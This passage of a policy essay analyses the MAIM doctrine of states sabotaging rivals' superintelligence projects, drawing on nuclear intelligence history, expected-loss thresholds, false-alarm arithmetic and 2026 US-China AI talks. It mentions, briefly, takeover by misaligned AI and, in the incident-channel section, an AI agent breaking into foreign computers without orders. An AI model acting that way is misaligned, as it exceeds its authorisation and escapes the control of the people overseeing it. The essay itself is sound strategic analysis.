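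Improvements like these have usually come after a crisis, as Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out. Anxiety about Soviet forces led to Corona, Iraq's secret plants led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Khan network led agencies to combine trade and shipping records. Allison and Herzog are concerned that AI will help states build nuclear weapons in secret. They express the contest as a simple index:

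advantage of the hider = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

The index starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which favours the detectors. These numbers are illustrative, and how the two terms grow matters more. The first grows smoothly because companies keep improving technology for commercial reasons, while the second rises in steps when a scandal prompts governments to act, so the hider gains between steps. Agencies that watch AI projects could fall behind too if they wait for a surprise before improving their methods.

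Baker advises starting early with an incomplete verification system, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large AI training runs would be no harder than problems arms control has already solved. That is encouraging for a treaty, but MAIM would have to work without one.

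### Uranium and chips

| | Nuclear weapons project | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have few other uses | Advanced chips, which companies buy in huge numbers for ordinary business |
| Physical signature | Strong for reactors, weak for centrifuge halls | Strong for large data centres, almost none for the research inside |
| Civilian cover | Nuclear power, usually under international inspection | Chatbots and cloud services, with no international inspection |
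| Measurable threshold | 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's benchmarks | None |
| Event that proves success | A test explosion | None that a company could not keep private |
| Ease of copying | A thief can copy a design but still needs the material | A thief can copy a finished model, though running it takes chips |
| Number of developers | About 25 states since the 1940s | At least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone |
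| Speed | Years to build the plants, then possibly days to enrich the last of the uranium | Length of software task that models can do doubles about every 3.6 months |

AI is the harder target in most rows, but some of the differences are smaller than they look. For example, the nuclear threshold is disputed. According to Baker, critics think a state could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the IAEA's amounts, or 1 to 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of 8, so 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb or several. Still, an analyst who knows how much plutonium a country has can set a lower and an upper limit on the number of bombs it could build, but nobody can use a count of chips to set similar limits for superintelligence.

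A civilian programme can help foreign intelligence as well as hinder it. Miller finds that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons effort more likely to be detected. But Bollfrass finds that agencies were more likely to mischaracterise programmes that produced nuclear energy, and that larger and more complex programmes were harder to assess even when agencies collected more information about them. Both findings can be true, because an agency can notice that a weapons effort exists and still misjudge how far it has got.

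No inspectors monitor civilian AI, but customers, investors and journalists follow it. Companies sell their models and announce their data centres, so outsiders learn a good deal about work that a military laboratory would hide. However, a company can approach automated research while building better programming tools for sale. Some governments have built up nuclear skills under a civil programme while putting off the decision to make a bomb, which the political scientist Vipin Narang calls hedging. An AI company could get just as close to a dangerous capability without anyone in government having considered whether to develop it.

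A test explosion comes too late to help a state stop a project, but it shows analysts whether their estimates were right. A nuclear analyst might wait a whole career for one test, whereas AI analysts can predict how well the next Chinese model will score and find out within months, at least if a company releases it. They could improve their forecasts quickly, as American analysts did around 1960, though skill at forecasting released models might not carry over to secret ones.

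Suppliers offer a less reliable advantage. Bollfrass found that estimates were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, although imported equipment would seem easier to follow than equipment a country makes for itself. Smuggling records did expose Libya, but American and British agencies underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they were already watching Khan's purchases for it.

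### Arnold's objections to MAIM

Comparing AI projects with nuclear ones helps to test Arnold's four objections in AI Frontiers: the proxies for AI progress are poor, there are many laboratories to watch, spying can provoke rivals, and AI can advance quickly.

Arnold accepts that states should track chips, computing power and data centres. But he argues that new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and that an observer could easily miss them. The nuclear record supports him, since inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but not any warhead research.

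His main example, DeepSeek's R1, is weaker, because an agency could have followed the algorithms by reading the company's papers. It could not do this with a company that keeps its methods secret, as the leading American developers mostly do. A better reply for MAIM's supporters is that any project still needs chips to test its ideas at scale and to run large numbers of automated AI researchers. If a state tracked chips and knew roughly how many a dangerous project would need, it could at least rule out smaller projects.

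Arnold points out that there are European developers such as Mistral as well as the dozen or more in the United States, and that many companies work at several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help with verification in the far future, when development might need less computing power and be less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist and might arrive too late. However, a state does not need to watch every laboratory equally closely, because only a few companies control the largest stocks of chips and nobody has trained a leading model across many small sites. The number of laboratories is therefore Arnold's weakest objection for now, though it would become stronger if developers learned to do more with less computing power.

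Arnold's worry about spying is harder to answer. Each side would have strong reasons for extreme secrecy, and he doubts that either would accept the other's espionage for the sake of stability. The Cold War is a partial counterexample. Some American–Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and presumably spies, without inspections, and the two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team negotiating the New START treaty with Russia, recalled that non-interference was one of the earliest and easiest points to settle.

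China and the United States might tolerate satellites over their data centres, because a photograph of a cooling tower does not help a rival build a better model. Both would be less willing to tolerate a spy copying their experiment records, because the records would reveal their methods as well as their progress.

Arnold also expects disinformation. China might understate its progress to avoid sabotage, perhaps using AI to help design the campaign. Companies looking for investors have an incentive to exaggerate their progress, so analysts could receive both exaggerated and understated accounts of the same laboratory.

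### How much warning a state would have

Arnold's concern about speed depends on how long automated research would take to produce superintelligence. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting "minutes, hours, or days", which would leave time only for an automatic response. Abecassis shares the concern in MIRI's analysis but gives no figure. Hendrycks, whom he quotes, thinks the process "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

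Nobody has observed such a process, so past data cannot settle the dispute. Its speed depends largely on whether AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. If so, a shortage of chips could slow them down however fast they thought. The process could be much quicker if they could make most of their progress by reasoning or with small experiments.

Even if Hendrycks's estimate of months is right, Abecassis thinks a red line at automated research would leave little margin for error. The time between an acceptable use, such as writing software, and a decisive one, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, could be very short. Iran's nuclear breakout time was similarly short because most of the enrichment work was already done.

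Governments have rarely moved that fast against nuclear programmes. The table gives approximate times for four cases, with the last two columns counted from when agencies noticed.

| Development | Time to notice | Until agencies agreed what it was | Until governments acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb test, 1949 | 5 days | Less than 3 weeks | Too late to prevent it |
| Iraq's secret enrichment programme, begun in 1981 | Nearly 10 years for most of it | Months | War had already begun |
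| Libya's first centrifuge deliveries, 1997 | 2 to 3 years | About 2 years | 3½ years, until the BBC China seizure |
| North Korea's Yongbyon reactor | Noticed during construction | Nearly 8 years after the 1984 warning | 10½ years after the warning, when North Korea agreed to a freeze |

The Soviet test is the only case in which agencies noticed and agreed within a month, and they had built a monitoring system to detect that signature. Even a response that fast would be too slow if automated research took days. It would leave plenty of time if the research took a year, but a response as slow as the one to Libya would not.

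These four cases are not a fair sample, and some of the delays were deliberate. In Libya, for example, the agencies waited to protect their sources. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports on a project that examined eight cases, including two of nuclear-capable rockets. The participants concluded that late intelligence was rarely the reason the United States failed to act effectively. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well and had considerable evidence about Israel's bomb, but policymakers had other priorities or saw no good way to stop either country.

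The White House acted almost immediately when it learned in the 1970s that South Korea intended to build nuclear weapons, and when it saw the first signs of a programme in Taiwan. The State Department had recently been embarrassed by the discovery that India had used American heavy water to make its first bomb, and the government wanted to avoid another such embarrassment. South Korea and Taiwan were also allies that depended on American protection, so pressure was likely to work. The United States and China would find it much harder to pressure each other.

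Governments might act faster against a project that threatened to make its owner dominant, as supporters of MAIM could argue, but they may also have good reasons to wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. If the two states don't reach a deal, the first watches until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Because it discovers progress partly by chance, it sometimes finds out too late. A state that followed the same strategy against an AI project would deliberately use up much of its warning time, and would be most exposed if research suddenly sped up.

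Sokolski recommends taking modest steps while the evidence is still ambiguous, before only drastic ones are left. For AI, modest steps might include tighter export controls or covert sabotage. But a state may have to repeat mild sabotage. In exercises that MIRI's Abecassis describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. After each attack, a state would have to find out how much damage it had done and how quickly its rival was recovering.

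METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still produced only a wide range of estimates, which gives some idea of how long a careful assessment takes today. A foreign intelligence service that had followed a company for years might need less time, but it would also see far less. If automated research took three months to reach superintelligence and the service needed eleven weeks to recognise what was happening, its government would have about two weeks to decide on an attack and carry it out, or more than nine months if the research took a year.

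## What a wrong estimate could cost

A government with two weeks to decide whether to attack would have to choose before it was sure what its rival was doing. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm an attack would cause and how much it would prevent.

### When sabotage looks worthwhile

Let *p* be the probability that a rival's project is dangerous, *L* the loss a state would suffer by leaving a dangerous project alone, and *C* the cost of sabotage. Assume for now that sabotage always works, and that it costs the same whether or not the project is dangerous. Doing nothing then costs p × L on average and sabotage costs C, so sabotage looks worthwhile when

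p > C / L

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the loss is 100 if the danger is real. A sabotage attack causes a loss of 10, through damaged trade and exposed hacking methods, and carries a 20% chance of a war that would cause a further loss of 100. The expected loss from attacking is 10 + 20 = 30, so the state should attack if it thinks the danger is more than 30% likely. If the attack worked only 60% of the time, it would prevent an average loss of 60 when the danger is real, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

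Now suppose that 10% of the projects a state watches are dangerous. Its analysts give a warning about 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 10% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No warning | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of 170 warnings, 80 are correct, or about 47%. That is above the 30% threshold, so the state attacks after every warning and hits 80 dangerous projects and 90 harmless ones.

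By its own accounting, the state is behaving sensibly. It loses 5,100 from its 170 attacks and 2,000 from the 20 dangerous projects it misses, a total of 7,100, whereas it would lose 10,000 if it never attacked. These figures leave out the harm to the countries it attacks. The state could reduce its total losses to 5,790 by having a separate team check each warning and attacking only if both teams agreed. It would then attack 64 dangerous projects and 9 harmless ones. But the second review takes time, and if a dangerous project had more than about a 29% chance of finishing during it, the state would do better to attack at once.

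The result also depends heavily on what the analysts believed beforehand. If they had thought 5% of projects were dangerous, the same warning would mean a 29.6% chance of danger, just under the threshold. If they had thought 30% were, it would mean a 77% chance. Two governments with equally good analysts could therefore receive the same warning and reach opposite decisions. Analysts can estimate a starting figure for nuclear weapons from about 25 past attempts, but there are no past attempts at superintelligence to estimate one from.

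A false alarm becomes more likely the longer a state watches a rival. If analysts review a harmless rival five times, each time with an independent 10% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If two harmless states each review the other five times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%.

Analysts share sources and assumptions, so real reviews would not be independent. A harmless project that looked suspicious once would probably look suspicious again. A series of such reviews is somewhat less likely to produce a false alarm than a series of independent ones, but a second team is also more likely to confirm the first team's mistake.

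### What each mistake could lead to

An attack on a harmless project could start a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney's reply to MAIM, points out that America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before hacking an American data centre, and a missile strike would probably be riskier. Even if the victim did not retaliate, it might move its work somewhere harder to find, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid.

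Covert sabotage is less provocative, but it could also lead the target to blame the wrong party. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a company that suspected sabotage might blame a foreign government for its own engineers' mistake. If the sabotage were real, the company might still blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder, since an advanced system could imitate another country's methods.

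Missing a dangerous project could be worse than any of this, because the rival might lose control of its system or gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Estimates of the harm vary enormously. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count takeover by misaligned AI among several credible catastrophic risks, meaning events that would kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would necessarily dominate the others, because another country might steal the model and nuclear forces might still deter an attack.

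A government that believes a miss would mean permanent subjugation will set a very low threshold for attacking. If the loss from a miss is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold in the example falls from 30% to 3%. The state would then attack after almost any alarm, and would come close to attacking without one, since 2.4% of the projects that raised no alarm are dangerous.

An overestimate can also do harm without any attack, by starting a race. The best-known case is the fear of a German atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Many scientists joined the American and British projects because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In 1942, as the Manhattan Project was getting under way, the German authorities concluded that a bomb was unlikely to affect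 the war and kept their work small. Germany never got a reactor working. American investigators learned how limited the German effort was only in late 1944, when they found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and failing to detect a bomb there would have been a disaster. But American work on the bomb continued after the reason for it had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had no bomb, while nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used its bombs against Japan in August 1945.

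The Allies also sabotaged the German project. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, a hydroelectric plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. A year later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock, killing civilian passengers. These attacks resembled the covert sabotage that MAIM's supporters have in mind, and the project they targeted was further from a bomb than the Allies feared. They could not start a war because the countries were already fighting one, but sabotage between the United States and China could escalate into war.

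Whether a similar overestimate would start an AI race depends on what each side thinks it can win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a table of payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, the state does better by racing whether or not the rival races, so it can decide without an intelligence estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs, arguing that racing makes a catastrophe more likely even for the winner. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Racing now yields 2 whatever the rival does, while holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back. The state should race only if it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to be racing. It would hold back at an estimate of 20% and race at 40%. If both states modestly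 overestimated this likelihood, they could end up in a race that neither wanted.

A state might also attack because it expects to be attacked. Although it knows its own project is harmless, it also knows that a false alarm could lead its rival to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing about nuclear weapons, called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is probably less acute for AI, because bombing a rival's data centres would not destroy the hackers and missiles the rival would use to retaliate, unless the rival's cyber forces had come to depend on AI running in those data centres. A state afraid of sabotage would more likely hide its work or hurry to finish it, and either response would look suspicious to its rival.

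### The RAND and Wildeford–Delaney objections

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr has since restated its main points, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of such strikes is not credible. He also argues that intelligence on the other side's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that because each side would fear missing the critical moment, both would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

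The point about hundreds of targets is weaker than the others. An attacker trying to stop one project would need to hit only that project's sites, and the largest companies concentrate much of their computing power in a few places. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. That would slow a project that still needed more chips but do little to stop one that already had enough.

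Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well continue. This would be a serious problem if the threat covered all advanced AI. If the threat covered only automated research, a state that held back could still sell chatbots and coding tools, whereas an attack might destroy the data centres that run them. A state would gain more by respecting a narrower red line, but a line around only automated research is also the hardest to monitor.

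Wildeford and Delaney focus on whether states would behave as MAIM predicts. Governments still regard training AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and the United States might take a Chinese threat of sabotage for a bluff. Most importantly, the attacker might itself be deterred by the risk of war. In the example, raising the chance of war from 20% to 40% would raise the expected loss from an attack to 50 and the threshold for attacking to 50%. A single warning, which implies a 47% chance of danger, would then no longer be enough to justify an attack.

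Refusing to attack on a single warning would reduce needless attacks, but it would also weaken deterrence, because a rival that knew about this policy could take more risks. MAIM therefore needs an attack to be safe enough for the attacker that the threat is credible, but dangerous enough that no state orders one carelessly.

### Does the danger come from the race itself?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence would create these dangers even without MAIM. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

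They are right that the temptation to attack does not depend on a doctrine. American planners considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 without one. But a doctrine can make attacks more or less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects, which would make sabotage easier to justify at home and abroad. If greater acceptance halved what the state in the example would lose by attacking, its threshold for attacking would fall to a 15% chance of danger. The state would then attack even after a second team had examined and rejected a warning, because the chance of danger would still be 16.5%.

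Supporters could answer that a credible threat would discourage states from starting dangerous projects. If it did, there would be fewer misses and fewer justified attacks, but a larger share of the remaining warnings would be false. Suppose the threat cut the share of dangerous projects from 10% to 2%. A warning would then be right only 14% of the time, and a state with a 30% threshold should ignore it. But its leaders could not easily see that their threat had worked, and an analyst who still assumed 10% would recommend an attack.

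### Do smaller steps limit the damage?

A government that starts with mild sabotage loses less if it is wrong. Suppose a small cyberattack causes a loss of 3 and reduces the expected loss from a dangerous project by 10. The threshold for attacking is still 30%, because the attack is less effective as well as less harmful, but each mistake causes a loss of 3 instead of 30. This is Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply, as long as the victim also regards the attack as small.

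But they also suggest that the rival's response would reveal its intentions. If it protected its project against further attack and ignored demands for openness, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This is much too strong, because any government whose data centres had just been attacked would want to protect them. Suppose 90% of dangerous projects and 70% of harmless ones would respond this way. Seeing the response would then raise the chance that the project is dangerous from 47% to 53%. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors is ambiguous for the same reason.

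Two of their other claims are hard to combine. They argue that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged it, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. They also say that early sabotage can signal that the rival has crossed a line. For the signal to work, the rival would have to notice the sabotage and know which line it had crossed. If its engineers blamed a software fault, the attacker might conclude that the rival had ignored the warning, and then escalate.

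### Can vague red lines deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by citing America's loosely defined threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. They also point out that many laws rely on words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave.

Acting early is a problem because a state that sabotages a rival's project decides alone, usually in secret, about something that has not happened yet. A judge, by contrast, hears evidence from both sides before deciding whether someone behaved reasonably, and a higher court can correct the judgment.

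Vague lines may still be better than precise ones that a rival can approach safely or that technical progress soon makes obsolete. They would probably make some companies more cautious. But a company with a harmless project cannot be sure that it won't cross a vague line, so vagueness increases the risk of a needless attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks between governments to make the lines clearer over time, and they accept that threatening sabotage over something as loosely defined as "AGI" would not work.

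Mazarr would instead give up the threat. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. In that case a mistaken estimate would matter less, because a state that fell behind would have time to recover. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

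Resilience would protect a harmless project from a false alarm, but it would protect a dangerous project equally well. If it reduced sabotage's chance of success to 60%, the attacker's threshold would rise to 50%, and one warning would no longer be enough. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends mainly on how fast automated research would go, since Mazarr's plan would be much less useful if a few months could decide the contest.

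### Would states choose to be watched?

A state with a harmless project has a strong reason to let its rival inspect it. If inspection reduced the rival's rate of false alarms from 10% to 2% per review, the chance of at least one false alarm in five reviews would fall from 41% to about 10%. A state with a dangerous project would want to refuse inspection. In principle, every state with a harmless project should therefore allow inspection, and refusal should be a clear sign of a dangerous one.

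Harmless states also have good reasons to refuse inspections. A leading state would reveal its methods to competitors. President Donald Trump made this argument in September 2026, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026): "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A trailing state may want to hide its weakness, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. Either might worry that inspectors would help the other side choose targets.

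MAIM also requires states to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The security that keeps out foreign saboteurs also keeps out thieves and terrorists, so a government would struggle to justify leaving it weak. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States strengthens its data centres, threatens massive retaliation, and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

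Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI projects, and also suggests that it hide and disperse parts of its own. Each country would like to see the other's projects while hiding its own, but if China also hid and dispersed parts of its projects, American analysts would know less and make more mistakes. The two countries could settle for partial openness, such as sharing a count of their chips, which would give each some reassurance about the size of the other's projects without exposing its own methods.

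Some states might also allow inspections only until they were ready to begin automated research. A government could admit inspectors for years, build up trust, and then expel them, as North Korea expelled the IAEA before resuming plutonium production. The expulsion would at least be a clear warning, which is an advantage over having no inspectors.

### The proposals of late 2026

When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly in wording, since Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The American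 name therefore does not mean that the two governments were discussing a red line for superintelligence.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would make results easier to compare if the governments ever exchanged those too, but Washington could not use the methods alone to learn what an untested Chinese model could do.

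The incident channel could prevent some mistakes. If an AI agent in one country broke into the other's computers without orders, officials could quickly explain that their government had not intended an attack. Reporting an incident quickly is probably easier than agreeing on what to report and getting the other side to believe it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites an American system for urgent intelligence that cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. But a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). A government running a secret project would also have no reason to report it.

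The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's account of the meeting was short and added little detail. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

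Trump's position may have changed between the two days, or he may see no conflict between opposing global rules and making a private arrangement with Xi. Either way, analysts have no published text to check China's behaviour against. Human involvement in military decisions could stop an automated system from retaliating after a false alarm, but it would not protect against a mistake the humans shared, such as the one American officials and analysts made before the Iraq war.

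Britain has proposed a broader "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek it. Independent checks could do the most to reduce false alarms, provided that both Washington and Beijing trusted the inspectors and the inspectors could see unreleased models. Disclosure would mainly help against accidents. A company that reported its incidents honestly might still not disclose how much of its research was done by AI, and each government would have to decide whether the other's reports were complete.

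The Next Web reported that on the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This proposal comes closest to a red line on capability. Unlike the threat of sabotage alone, it would let companies continue if they could show that it was safe. But the suggested measure was Pachocki's pretraining loss, so a company could stay under the limit while reinforcement learning made its models much better at research. Governments that adopted the same limit as a red line would also have to rely on test figures that only the company could produce.
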